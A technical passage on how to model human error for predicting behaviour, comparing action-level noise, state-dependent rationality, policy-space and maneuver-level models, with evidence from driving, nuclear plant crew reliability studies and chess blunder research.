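The model also assumes that people are close to optimal, because the expected return counts every future loss from a bad habit. Suppose an observer considers only two policies, one that cuts in at 99% of merges and one that cuts in at 1%. If the driver has 100 merges ahead of her and each cut-in loses 2 points, the first policy's expected return is 196 points lower. At β = 1, the observer would have to see 43 cut-ins in a row before the first policy became more likely, but at β = 0.01, one would be enough. A β estimated from single actions therefore can't simply be reused for policies.

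For the same reason, the model predicts worse habits in rare states than in common ones. A driver who meets a certain kind of merge once a year loses little by handling it badly every time.

Finally, this model requires a lot of computation. A softmax needs only the value of each action, while this model needs two networks trained against each other and then a third for prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan found that training the first two was prone to instability. They had to use larger batches of simulated experience than for a single policy, and they calculated a separate distribution for each kitchen.

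### Newer ways to infer a partner's policy

The original model also assumes that the person's policy never changes during a run. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) drops this assumption. The method, TALENTS, starts with recordings of artificial agents playing a harder version of Overcooked. A network compresses each recording into a latent vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the vectors into a small number of strategies. The robot practices with partners that use each strategy. When it meets a new partner, it gives every strategy a weight and raises the weights of those that predict the partner's actions well.

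After each update, TALENTS redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among all strategies, which lets it respond when the partner switches strategies. Suppose one strategy cuts in at 90% of merges and the other at 10%, and a driver cuts in 20 times before switching from the first to the second. Under plain Bayesian updating, she would have to wait at 20 merges before the two strategies became equally likely again. If TALENTS redistributes 5% of the weight each time, the second strategy becomes more likely after two waits.

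In games with artificial partners who changed strategy halfway through, a version of TALENTS without this sharing failed to adjust and scored worse in the second half. When 119 people recruited online played with TALENTS and two other agents, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others. This study compared complete agents, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from inferring each person's strategy. TALENTS also depends on its new partner resembling the artificial agents it learned from.

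*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents policies as short computer programs. Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many programs, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", that could explain a person's recent actions, and then applies Bayes' rule to them. Each program gives its chosen action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others, so the model combines a lasting rule with occasional independent slips. ROTE works without a reward function, and therefore without assuming that the person is close to optimal.

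Jha and colleagues had ten people act out ten simple routines on a map of squares, and asked 25 others to predict what these people would do next. ROTE predicted the actions about as accurately as the human observers. It was better than them on some repetitive routines but worse at anticipating a clockwise patrol or a goal such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The test suited ROTE because the people acting out the routines were following scripts. Driving to work may be similar, but merging into heavy traffic probably isn't.

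### An older version of the choice

Economists also had to decide where to put the noise in models of games. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every player is more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones, and expects the other players to do the same. McKelvey and Palfrey's original 1995 version, which *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) restates, applies the noise to whole strategies, where a strategy is a plan for every decision a player might face.

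McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, apply it to each decision instead. They use the *agent form* of a game, which treats a player as a team with a separate member for each decision. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) traces this idea to Kuhn and Selten. With the exponential formula, each member chooses by a softmax over the values of the actions available at its decision.

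The two versions can predict different behavior even in games that standard theory treats as equivalent. In the *centipede game*, two players take turns. On each turn, a player either stops the game and takes the larger of two payoffs, or passes, which increases the larger payoff for whoever stops next. Suppose each player has up to three turns and one of them has β = 0, so she chooses completely at random. If she decides at each turn, she stops at her first turn with probability 50%. If she instead picks one of four plans (stop at the first, second or third turn, or never), that probability is 25%. If her plan must also cover turns she would never reach because she has already stopped, she has eight plans, half of which stop at the first turn, so the probability is 50% again.

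In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 192 people play six such games in all three formats. Games ended at stage 4.00 on average when players picked from four plans, and at stage 3.86 in each of the other two formats. The difference is in the expected direction but small. Results from picking from four plans differed significantly from those of deciding turn by turn in only two of the six games. The best-fitting model combined noise with differences in how many steps ahead players reason about each other, so noise was not the whole explanation.

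These strategies differ somewhat from the policies in Laidlaw and Dragan's model. A player can draw a new strategy for every game, and in the centipede game she never faces the same decision twice within one game. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether people choose noisily between plans or between moves, but not about whether they repeat their errors.

Game theorists have also let the noise differ between decisions, as Lerner does with β(s). Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019), in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, learn a separate rationality coefficient for each point where a player chooses. These coefficients can be easier to distinguish from the stakes in a game than for a lone driver. Ling and colleagues give the example of a strong and a weak player of rock-paper-scissors, in which some winning moves earn more than others. The two play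 differently because their coefficients differ, and no payoffs that treat both players alike could produce this difference.

McKelvey and Palfrey's results show why the distinction matters for inferring what people want. Players in an earlier centipede experiment kept passing when, under standard theory, they should have stopped. Researchers had explained this partly by altruism, but noise at each decision could produce the same behavior.

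### Combining states and policies

An error level β(s) describes where a person's choices are unreliable, while a policy-space model describes what this particular person tends to do. A driver can have a habit of cutting in and also be less reliable in fog, so the two ideas need not compete. Lerner cites the Boltzmann policy distribution as a promising line of research and not as a rival. A simple way to combine them is

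πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(β(s) [Q(s, a) + bᵢ(s, a)]),

where bᵢ(s, a) is person i's repeated bias toward action a in state s, measured in points. The bias stays the same from one visit to the next, while the noise is fresh each time.

Suppose cutting in loses 2 points. An ordinary driver has no bias, while a pushy driver acts as if cutting in were worth 4 points more than it is. Let β be 1 in clear weather and 0.25 in fog.

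| | Cuts in, clear weather | Cuts in, fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver | 12% | 38% |
| Pushy driver | 88% | 62% |

If one driver in five is pushy, the average error rate in clear weather is 27%. After seeing a driver cut in at three out of three merges, an observer can be 99% sure that the driver is pushy, and the predicted chance of a cut-in at the next merge rises to 87%. In fog, the predicted chance for the same driver would be 62%, provided her bias doesn't change with the weather.

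The combined form makes a testable prediction. Fog should make the ordinary driver err more often and the pushy driver less often, because noise disrupts bad habits as well as good ones. With β(s) alone, and no negative values, fog could only increase errors.

We can also write the formula as a product, exp(β(s) bᵢ(s, a)) × exp(β(s) Q(s, a)), where the first factor represents habit and the second the pursuit of reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a similar combination in Minecraft. They recorded five people building houses and compared several models of them, including piKL, a method that plans for reward but favors actions that are likely under an imitation model.

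| Model of the builder | Prediction error (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for reward only | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation only | 1.89 | 41% |
| Both (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Imitation alone predicted single actions slightly better, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Planning alone built faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The combination came close to people on both measures. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that an imitation model predicted people better when it could use their past actions as well as the current state. One reason they give is that such a model can represent a mixture of people with different policies.

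Estimating the combined form requires further assumptions, because a strong bias and a low β can produce the same error rate in one driver. An observer who knows the true gap can estimate β from several drivers by assuming that their biases average zero. Suppose the gap is 2 and two drivers err at 27% and 5% of merges. Their log-odds of an error are −1 and −3, which average −2, so β is 1 and their biases toward cutting in are +1 and −1. But if a badly designed merge makes everyone more prone to cut in, the biases don't average zero, and the estimate of β will be too low.

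A model with a separate bias for every person, state and action would also have far too many values to estimate, so the modeler has to decide which states should share a bias.

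## When is a maneuver the better unit?

A driving instructor usually tells a learner that her overtaking needs work, rather than that she is unreliable at 80 km/h with a truck 15 meters ahead. He can demonstrate an overtake, watch her repeat it, judge it against a standard and have her practice it again if she does it badly. Flying instructors also divide their subject into maneuvers. *Hand by Hand* (2025), which describes an assistant for learning practical skills, uses four flying tasks: straight and level flight, takeoff and climb, a steep turn, and a landing without engine power.

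Safety engineers have a different reason to model error at the level of the maneuver. They estimate the risk of an accident by listing the events that could lead to it, such as a crew failing to isolate a leak in time, so they need the probability of failing the whole task rather than of getting each button press wrong.

### A maneuver as an option

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalized this unit for reinforcement learning as the *option*. An option m has a set of states where it can start, an inner policy that gives the probability of each action while it lasts, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending it in each state. For example, an overtake can start when the driver is close behind a slower truck and the road ahead is clear. The inner policy covers pulling out, passing and returning. The overtake stops once the driver is back in her lane,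 whether in front of the truck or behind it.

The simplest error model gives each maneuver its own rationality coefficient:

P(a | s, m) ∝ exp(βₘ Qₘ(s, a)),

where Qₘ(s, a) is the value of action a to someone who is carrying out maneuver m. For example, the driver could have β = 2 for merges and β = 0.5 for overtakes.

She also has to decide which maneuver to start. A second softmax can describe this choice:

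P(m | s) ∝ exp(β₀ Q(s, m)).

Here Q(s, m) is the reward she expects until the maneuver stops, plus the long-run value of the state in which it stops. Suppose overtaking on a short stretch of road is worth 3 points less than staying behind the truck. With β₀ = 1, she will try it 4.7% of the time, even if she handles the car perfectly once she has pulled out.

### When two maneuvers share a state

Lerner's argument that states partly reveal the maneuver holds where people reach a state during only one maneuver. In those states, β(s) can replace βₘ. ILEED's simulation with a door, lava and an empty room met this condition because each skill was used in a different part of the map.

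The argument fails when the same state occurs in two maneuvers. In aerobatics, a full loop and a half-loop with a roll at the top begin with the same pull upward, so an aircraft can have the same speed, height and attitude in both. On the road, suppose a driver is in the middle of her lane at 80 km/h, 15 meters behind a truck. Usually she is keeping her lane, but sometimes she has given up an overtake and dropped back. In both cases she should ease off to open the gap. She fails to 2% of the time when keeping her lane and 40% of the time after an aborted overtake, when she is still in a hurry to pass.

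If nine in ten visits to this state are ordinary lane keeping and the tenth is the aborted overtake, a model based on position and speed will predict an error rate of 5.8% for every visit. That is nearly three times the actual rate for lane keeping and about a seventh of the rate for the aborted overtake. More data will not fix this, because 5.8% is the correct average over all visits to the state.

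Adding the current maneuver to the state solves the problem. The state becomes the pair (s, m), and the error level becomes β(s, m). The model with one coefficient per maneuver is then a special case of a state-dependent error level, in which β(s, m) is the same for every s. With 1,000 states and six maneuvers, this model has six error levels to estimate instead of 6,000. It assumes that a merge, for example, has the same error level in light and heavy traffic, so the error rate differs only if the value gap does.

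But sensors record positions and speeds, not maneuvers, so the observer has to infer m. Suppose the driver's turn signal is still blinking after 60% of aborted overtakes, but blinks during only 3% of ordinary lane keeping. If the observer sees it blinking, the probability of an aborted overtake rises by Bayes' rule from 10% to 69%, and the predicted error rate rises from 5.8% to 28%. That is much closer to, though still below, the 40% the observer would predict if it knew the driver had aborted an overtake.

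A little history in the state can sometimes replace a maneuver label. If the state records whether the car was in the other lane during the last five seconds, the observer can recognize the aborted overtake. But if two drivers have both spent the last minute behind the truck, the observer cannot tell from recent history which one is about to overtake and which is content to follow.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

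Psychologists, notably James Reason, distinguish three kinds of error. In a *slip*, a person has a good plan but carries out an action wrongly, as when a driver reaches for the turn signal and switches on the wipers. In a *lapse*, she forgets part of the plan, such as checking over her shoulder. In a *mistake*, she does what she planned, but the plan was wrong, as when there was never enough room to overtake.

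Action noise describes slips reasonably well, but the other two kinds of error are harder to express without modeling maneuvers. A mistake can be a poor choice of maneuver, which the model above represents with a low β₀. A modeler with only one β would have to make the driver clumsy at everything to explain her bad judgment about when to pass.

To represent a lapse, such as a skipped step, a model must keep track of what the driver has already done. Suppose that a proper merge consists of checking the mirror, signaling, looking over the shoulder and steering, in that order. The positions and speeds of the cars do not show whether the driver has looked, so a model based only on them rates steering as equally good whether she has or not. An option can represent the omission if its inner policy depends on everything that has happened since the maneuver began. It can then also represent steps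 done in the wrong order, such as signaling after the car has started to move across.

Nuclear power plant crews make such errors even with written instructions in front of them. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* classifies misreading or skipping a step in a procedure as a slip or lapse, and notes that this can happen even when the instructions are perfectly clear.

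A late start is also hard to describe as a series of independent errors. Suppose a driver should begin a merge now but has a 27% chance of wrongly waiting each half second. The chance that she starts at least two seconds late is 0.27⁴, or about 0.5%. A driver who was slow to check her mirror would be that late much more often. A maneuver model can give the delay its own distribution.

Researchers can also divide the delay into parts. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) measures how drivers respond when an automated car prompts them to take control. Its measures include how long the driver takes to first look at the road, to look at a mirror, and to move a pedal by more than 10%. If she brakes late, these measures can help show whether she looked late or looked in time and then hesitated.

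### A probability for each task

*Human reliability analysis* is the longest practical tradition of placing error at the level of maneuvers. An analyst gives each task a nominal error probability, then adjusts it for the conditions under which people will perform it. An older procedure by Bell takes these steps in the same order, then assesses dependence, or how much one failure changes the probability of the next.

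SPAR-H, a simplified method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses, divides a task into diagnosis, with a nominal error probability of 0.01, and action, with 0.001. The analyst multiplies these probabilities by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, the design of the controls and displays, fitness for duty, and how the crew organizes its work. Fitness for duty includes fatigue, which the analyst usually rates once for the whole task.

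If all eight conditions are ordinary, every factor is 1 and the task has an error probability of 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. Now suppose that an essential display is missing or misleading, for which SPAR-H has a factor of 50. If this affects only the diagnosis, the total is

0.01 × 50 + 0.001 = 0.501.

If the analyst also doubles the diagnosis figure for stress and doubles it again for complexity, the combined factor F is 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2 is no longer a probability. When three or more factors are unfavorable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction. With N as the nominal probability, it is

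P(error) = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1) = 2 / 2.99 = 0.67.

This formula multiplies the odds of an error by F. Under a softmax with two actions, the odds of an error are exp(−β × value gap), so multiplying them by F has the same effect as subtracting ln F from β × value gap. SPAR-H's correction follows the same curve as the Boltzmann model, but it isn't limited to β ≥ 0, so it can make failure more likely than success.

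### Predictions and simulator crews

*The International HRA Empirical Study*, from the NRC, compares predictions of this kind with the performance of licensed crews in a Norwegian simulator. Thirteen teams of analysts made their predictions without knowing how the crews had done.

In one task, a plant had lost the water supply to its steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. The crew had to start emergency cooling before the generators boiled dry. In this method, pumps force water into the reactor circuit while relief valves let it out. The crew's instructions were to begin when the water level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. None of ten crews failed when the gauges worked, but seven of ten failed when two gauges stuck above 12%.

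Both versions had the same aim and deadline, but a single error level for the task would have been badly wrong because the average failure rate of 35% describes neither version. A maneuver-based model must also include the situation, which human reliability analysis does with multipliers.

The failure count is also a crude measure of skill. Of the three crews that succeeded with stuck gauges, only one worked out that the gauges were wrong, and it had more time because it had been slow at an earlier step. The other two started the emergency cooling because pressure in the reactor circuit had risen, which was a separate reason to start it. They had caused the rise themselves without meaning to trigger the cooling, one by starting a safety system by hand and the other by failing at a different step.

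Whatever method they used, the teams generally predicted higher failure rates for harder tasks, but their predictions varied widely. Even excluding the highest and lowest predictions for each task, they differed by a factor of about 10 in the lost-water scenarios and up to about 100 in the ruptured-tube scenarios. Many of the predicted failure rates were too low for the hardest tasks, although most were above 10% for failure with stuck gauges. No method's predictions were consistently too high or too low.

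Two teams applied SPAR-H differently. One usually treated following a procedure as pure action and counted misleading gauges as complexity, where a factor of 5 would give an error probability of 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. The other included diagnosis for the scenarios with lost water and counted misleading gauges under displays, where the factor of 50 would give about 0.5. These figures are illustrative, but they show that analysts who read the same manual differently can produce estimates a hundred times apart. NRC reports that the first team's actual predictions for the hardest tasks were too low.

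The methods also overestimated how often one failure would lead to another. A standard formula for moderate dependence replaces an error probability p with (1 + 6p) / 7, which raised one SPAR-H prediction from 5.8% to 19.2%. But all seven crews that missed the first deadline when the gauges were stuck started the cooling within the next 25 minutes, the last with a minute to spare. By then, the gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to recognize.

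These comparisons can expose only large errors. If none of 14 crews fails, the 90% interval for the failure probability runs from about 0.01% to 13%. The crews were also one member short and practiced this emergency only once every six years.

The NRC ran a second study in the United States with four crews and nine teams of analysts, who could visit the plant and interview its trainers. The analysts' predictions appeared to improve and mostly matched how difficult the tasks were. The teams using SPAR-H still agreed with one another less than teams using ASEP, another simple method. Even when teams gave similar probabilities, they sometimes expected the crews to fail for different reasons.

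The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, separates detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Researchers are also replacing expert judgment with counts from simulators. Kim, Chang and Park (2022) show how to calculate error probabilities from two large collections of simulator data.

### Scores for driving and flying

Developers of self-driving software now report a score for each kind of maneuver. Two recent systems were tested on Bench2Drive, which *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes. The test assigns each of its 220 simulated routes to one or more of five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

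The system in *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) scored 88% on emergency braking, 76% on overtaking and 61% on merging. It gained 19 points on overtaking but only 7 on merging. The other system, BevAD, beat the previous best by 8 points at merging and 23 at giving way, but did worse than its best competitors at the other three skills. These drivers therefore have no single ranking, and one β for each would hide how they differ. The categories are broad, though, and "merging" also includes complex intersections, so a low merging score does not show which of the two is the problem.

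These are scores for software, which can repeat the same route as often as its developers like. Tests of human pilots use similar units. For *From signal to construct evidence*, 40 pilots in Canada with 20 to 1,800 hours of experience flew a takeoff, a steep turn, a stall with recovery and a landing in a real Cessna 172, each with an instructor on board. Assessing each maneuver separately could show that a pilot turns well but lands poorly, though a single poor landing could be due to a gust of wind rather than a lack of skill.

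*Hand by Hand* also varies the conditions for each of its four tasks, with two normal scenarios and two abnormal ones, such as flying in extreme weather. With enough flights, a design like this could distinguish a pilot who is bad at steep turns from one who is bad at flying in storms.

### Finding, counting and transferring maneuvers

To estimate an error level for each maneuver, researchers must first divide the recordings into maneuvers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) sorts 20-second clips of driving into turns, lane changes, stops at traffic controls, and driving without a visible maneuver. These four groups contain 16,192 clips, or about 90 hours of video. A program proposed labels from steering, speed and turn signals, and people watched every clip in the main analysis to check them. A turn signal alone did not count as a lane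 change, because drivers also signal without moving over. Lane changes, merges and exits still shared a single label.

*Explainable Recognition of Complex Flight Maneuvers via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that there is no public standard dataset for recognizing flight maneuvers, so it uses its own, created in a simulator with nine types of maneuver.

Dividing the data by maneuver also leaves few examples of each. If a driver botches 2 of 10 overtakes, the 95% interval for her error rate runs from about 6% to 51%. A modeler can narrow this interval by assuming that she resembles other drivers, or that her overtaking resembles her lane changing. Either assumption makes it harder to detect the unusual weakness that the maneuver model was meant to reveal.

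New tasks are the hardest case, because a model with a separate β for each maneuver has no data for setting β when the driver reaches her first roundabout. A model based on state features can extrapolate from the speed, traffic and visibility, although it may do so badly. Human reliability analysis can cover tasks that nobody has yet performed, because it builds each estimate from a few nominal probabilities and general factors. But the analyst has to judge which factors apply, and the two SPAR-H teams disagreed about that.

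## Do people's errors in fact follow the state?

To test whether a person's error level varies by state, researchers need many decisions in identical states and a reliable way to tell which ones were wrong. They can get both from chess endgames but neither from road traffic. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every chess position with up to six pieces, and the most common of these positions occur thousands of times in online games.

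Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these solutions to check human decisions. They counted a move as a *blunder* if it worsened the result the player could have forced, for example by turning a win into a draw. Their data contained 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by the world's strongest players in international tournaments. They left out positions in which the opponent could already force a win, since no move there could make the result worse.

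### Dangerous positions

Their main measure of difficulty is *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 10 of a player's 20 legal moves are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.5, which is also the chance that she would blunder if she moved at random.

A rise of 0.2 in blunder potential had a larger effect on the blunder rate than a 600-point difference in rating. Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often at any potential than amateurs rated 1800 did at a potential 0.2 higher, although the rating formula implies that an 1800 player would score about 97% against a 1200 player. Even players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

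Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder. They used 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| What the program knew | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential | 0.73 |
| Both players' ratings | 0.55 |
| Time left on the clock | 0.53 |
| Several measures of the position's difficulty | 0.75 |
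| The same measures, ratings and time | 0.75 |

Ratings and time did not improve predictions once the program had the position's difficulty as an input. Skill still matters, because a small advantage on each move adds up over a whole game. Its effect is easier to see when the position stays the same. Anderson and colleagues trained the program separately on each of 25 positions that had more than 500 blunders. The player's rating alone gave an average accuracy of 0.62, and adding the time left raised it to 0.63.

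They suggest asking the same question about driving, where people tend to blame accidents on inexperienced or distracted drivers. A good driver on a dangerous road may well make mistakes more often than a bad driver on a safe one.

### More ways to go wrong

It would be easy to conclude that β falls in dangerous positions, but a much simpler model reproduces most of the pattern. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder, and that c is the same in every position. With n legal moves, of which b are blunders, her blunder rate is

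b / (c(n − b) + b).

The best fit is a c of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players, which gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs (c = 15) | Top players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The amateur's blunder rate rises about fiftyfold from the first row to the last because she has more blunders available and fewer sound moves. Her preference for sound moves stays the same throughout. In a softmax, c corresponds to exp(β × value gap), so the model needs only one β if every blunder loses the same amount. Similarly, with β = 1 and a value gap of 2, our driver errs at 12% of merges if she has one wrong action available and at 40% if she has five.

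An extra 100 rating points also seems to cut the blunder rate by about the same proportion in safe and dangerous positions. When Anderson and colleagues plotted blunder rates against ratings on a logarithmic scale, the curves for different blunder potentials were almost parallel. On average, then, a model can capture much of the effect of skill with one error level per player.

It doesn't go all the way. The formula gives the same blunder rate for any two positions with the same n and the same b, but such positions turned out to differ. Among them, the program could still predict blunders with an average accuracy of 0.70 by looking one move further ahead, at how many of the opponent's replies would be blunders. When only one move was sound, players blundered more often if the opponent would have had trouble punishing the mistake. (When only one move was a blunder, the relationship was reversed,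 and nobody has explained why.)

So c does vary from position to position, but the cause could be the value gap instead of β. A blunder loses fewer points on average if the opponent is likely to miss it. Suppose a player's move turns a win, worth 1 point, into a draw, worth half a point. If the opponent immediately makes a mistake that restores the win 40% of the time, the average loss is only 0.3 points instead of 0.5. Even if we know the game's solution perfectly, we can't use it alone to work out what a move is worth against a fallible opponent, so we still can't tell carelessness from low stakes.

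### When stronger players do worse

Blunders in some positions are much harder to explain with one error level per player. Anderson and colleagues looked at the most common positions one by one. In several of them, strong players blundered as often as weak ones, and in several others they blundered more often.

The strong players were probably not blundering on purpose. In the examples where they did worse than weaker players, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win had no long-term benefit. Haste doesn't seem to explain the errors either. In the journal version of *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017) looked only at players who had at least ten seconds left and took longer than the median time over the move. Weaker players still did better in the same positions.

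If each player had a single β, the player with the higher β would blunder less in every position. Giving each position its own difficulty, which scales everyone's β up or down, wouldn't change the players' order. The model has to let different people be good at different positions, as the skill vectors in ILEED do. These positions are therefore better evidence than the main curve that the error level depends on both the person and the state.

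But a separate β for each player and position may still be the wrong remedy. Anderson and colleagues compare their finding to the way children learn English verbs. A child first says "spoke", then learns the past-tense rule and says "speaked", and finally learns the exception. Intermediate chess players may likewise have learned a rule of thumb that fails in certain endgames. They would then make the same wrong move every time, and a low β would misdescribe this systematic error. Blunder rates can't settle this because they don't show which wrong move a player made. The study gives examples of such positions but doesn't estimate how common they are.

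### The same board with a different past

How a chess position arose seems to affect the moves people choose, even though the rules make that history almost irrelevant to which move is best. Anderson and colleagues compared blunder rates in the same position after each of the two moves opponents most often played to reach it. The rates differed by at least 5 percentage points in more than 10% of frequent positions, and by at least 20 points in more than 1%.

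They offer two explanations. The previous move may draw the player's attention to one part of the board, or it may reveal whether the players have been following a sensible plan. Either would be evidence against a model in which error depends only on the current position, and the second fits a maneuver-based model quite well.

Some of the smaller differences are probably chance. The comparison required only 50 examples of each previous move. If the true blunder rate is 10% after both moves, two samples of 50 will differ by 5 points or more about 40% of the time. Differences of 20 points are harder to explain by chance.

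The time left on the clock also affects errors, but mostly at the very end. In games with three minutes per player, blunder rates hardly changed until about ten seconds remained, when they ranged from about 5% to 7.5%, depending on skill. In the last moments they approached 11% for players of all skill levels, so skill made the least difference then. Time can therefore be a poor predictor of errors across all decisions and still have a large effect on the few made in the final seconds.

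### Programs that predict human moves

Newer programs learn to predict human moves, including mistakes, from large collections of online games, without an explicit β. The most accurate is Maia-3, which was trained to predict a move from the position and both players' ratings (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*). It correctly predicted 57.1% of moves in a test set of 884,049 positions, compared with 55.9% for the previous best program and 52.0% for its predecessor, Maia-2.

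These programs can let the effect of skill vary from position to position. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how a player's rating changes the way Maia-2 processes the features of the board. Maia-2 can therefore represent a position in which stronger players do worse than weaker ones, but it still treats all players with similar ratings alike.

Maia-2 receives only the current position. Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions, because Monroe and colleagues think that players' earlier moves may reveal their plans and weaknesses. The two programs differ in many other ways, so Maia-3's gain of five percentage points over Maia-2 does not measure how much the past matters.

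Accuracy of this kind is also a poor test of an error model. *Otter* (2026) reports that its program, which uses the clock and the history of the game, systematically predicts too few blunders, as do all earlier programs. This is because, if 60% of players find the sound move in a position and 40% blunder, a program that names the most likely move is right most often if it never predicts a blunder there.

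We can avoid this by drawing moves at random according to the predicted probabilities. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, did so with two versions of a program, one of which received information about the clock. By the usual measure, the clock hardly seemed to matter. It raised accuracy by only 0.73 percentage points overall, and by 2.45 points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left. The blunder rates in those last positions are more revealing:

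| Who chose the moves | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| Human players | 11.6% |
| Program with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Program without a clock | 9.5% |
| Program with the real clock replaced by a comfortable one | 9.0% |

All four rows use the same boards, so the difficulty of the positions can't explain the differences. The program without clock information had to average over relaxed and hurried play, and it predicted about 18% too few blunders. The last row shows what the program had learned about time, which may differ from how these players would have played with more time. Players who run short of time may also be worse at endgames anyway.

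The result supports a state-dependent error level, provided the state includes the clock as well as the pieces. A modeler who records only the pieces will predict the wrong error rate when a player is short of time.

There is also evidence that individual players have lasting habits, as a policy-space model assumes. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that could reliably identify players from a few of their games. *Matilda* (2026) reports that researchers have improved accuracy by four to five percentage points by adapting a program to a single player. This required at least 5,000 of that player's games; with about 1,000, the general program was often better.

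A habit isn't necessarily a mistake, since a player can have a favorite among several sound moves. Habits also aren't rigid. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the same amateur won't always make the same decision in the same position, which puts the highest achievable prediction accuracy far below 100%.

### How far ahead people look

People may also err because they don't look far enough ahead, and how far they look may depend on the situation. Kim and colleagues cite several experiments that support this. Keramati and colleagues (2016) found that time pressure can make planning shallower, and Huys and colleagues (2012) found that a large loss can make people stop exploring the line of action that leads to it. Eluchans and colleagues (2025) found that people adjust their planning to the demands of the task.

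The model that Kim and colleagues fitted to pedestrians and drivers mixes planners that look different distances ahead:

P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) × πₕ(a | s).

Here πₕ is the planner that plans h steps ahead, and p(h | s) is its weight in state s. The planning horizons were 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps on the street and between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds on the highway. Kim and colleagues trained the planners and their shared reward with equal weights, then froze the planners and fitted the weights to each person's recorded actions.

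A mixture like this can produce different error rates in different states even if its weights are the same in all of them. In the version of our driver's merge where cutting in gains 3 points at once but risks a scrape, a planner that counts only the immediate reward cuts in, while one that looks further ahead waits. On the straight road, needless braking loses a point immediately, so both planners hold steady. If the first planner has a weight of 0.27 everywhere, the driver errs at 27% of merges and never on the straight road. As with blunder potential, the modeler has to show that letting the weights vary by state improves the model.

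The table repeats the accuracies that Kim and colleagues found for 52 pedestrians and 47 drivers. It also adds a second measure, "probability", which is the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to each action the person took. An *episode* is one run of the task.

| Model | Street: accuracy | Street: probability | Highway: accuracy | Highway: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights set for each state | 0.647 | 0.21 | 0.718 | 0.22 |
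| Weights fixed for each episode | 0.617 | 0.19 | 0.675 | 0.18 |
| Plain imitation | 0.689 | 0.39 | 0.794 | 0.54 |

Weights that varied by state did better on both tasks, but the fixed weights were a weak baseline. The model set them from the first state of each episode and then kept them, even if the traffic changed completely. In one training run on the highway, Kim and colleagues also fitted constant weights to all of a person's training data. This raised accuracy from 0.674 to 0.694, compared with 0.720 for the weights that varied by state, so more than two fifths of the original advantage came from how they had chosen the fixed weights. The remaining advantage was fairly consistent across drivers, with the varying weights giving higher probabilities to the actions of 40 of the 47.

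The highway accuracies are also easy to misread. Drivers did nothing in 79.4% of the test decisions, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would have matched plain imitation and beaten the mixture of planners. The probabilities are a better guide, and they put plain imitation far ahead on both tasks. The component that sets the weights is itself a small imitation model, because it learns from people's actions in each state. Some of its advantage over fixed weights may come from this flexibility rather than from foresight.

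The study is least convincing as a measure of individual people. Kim and colleagues repeated the training and estimated each time how much each driver's planning depth changed near another vehicle. On the highway, these estimates correlated at only 0.17 to 0.28 between runs, compared with above 0.5 on the street. Each driver's highway change, averaged over three runs, correlated at 0.42 with how impulsive they said they were, after adjusting for their scores in the task. On the street, this correlation had the opposite sign and could easily have been due to chance.

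The model's estimates also don't separate foresight from noise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if people's choices become noisier near a vehicle, the estimated planning depth can change even when the true depth does not. A driver with a low β(s) in heavy traffic could therefore appear to plan differently there. Kim and colleagues propose changing people's foresight directly, for instance by putting the same person under time pressure, and checking whether the estimate changes accordingly.

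### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have fitted action, state and policy models of error to the same human data. Laidlaw and Dragan compared action noise with a policy-space model in Overcooked but did not include a state-dependent β. Lerner planned to compare all three but never obtained results. In ILEED's two experiments with human data, letting expertise vary by state brought no improvement.

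Chess would be a good place to try, since players who play thousands of games will sometimes return to the same endgame. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, of which 10 are blunders, and a player chose one particular blunder last time. The models give very different probabilities that she will play exactly that move again:

| Model | Chance of the same blunder |
|---|---|
| Action noise, with c = 15 everywhere | 0.6% |
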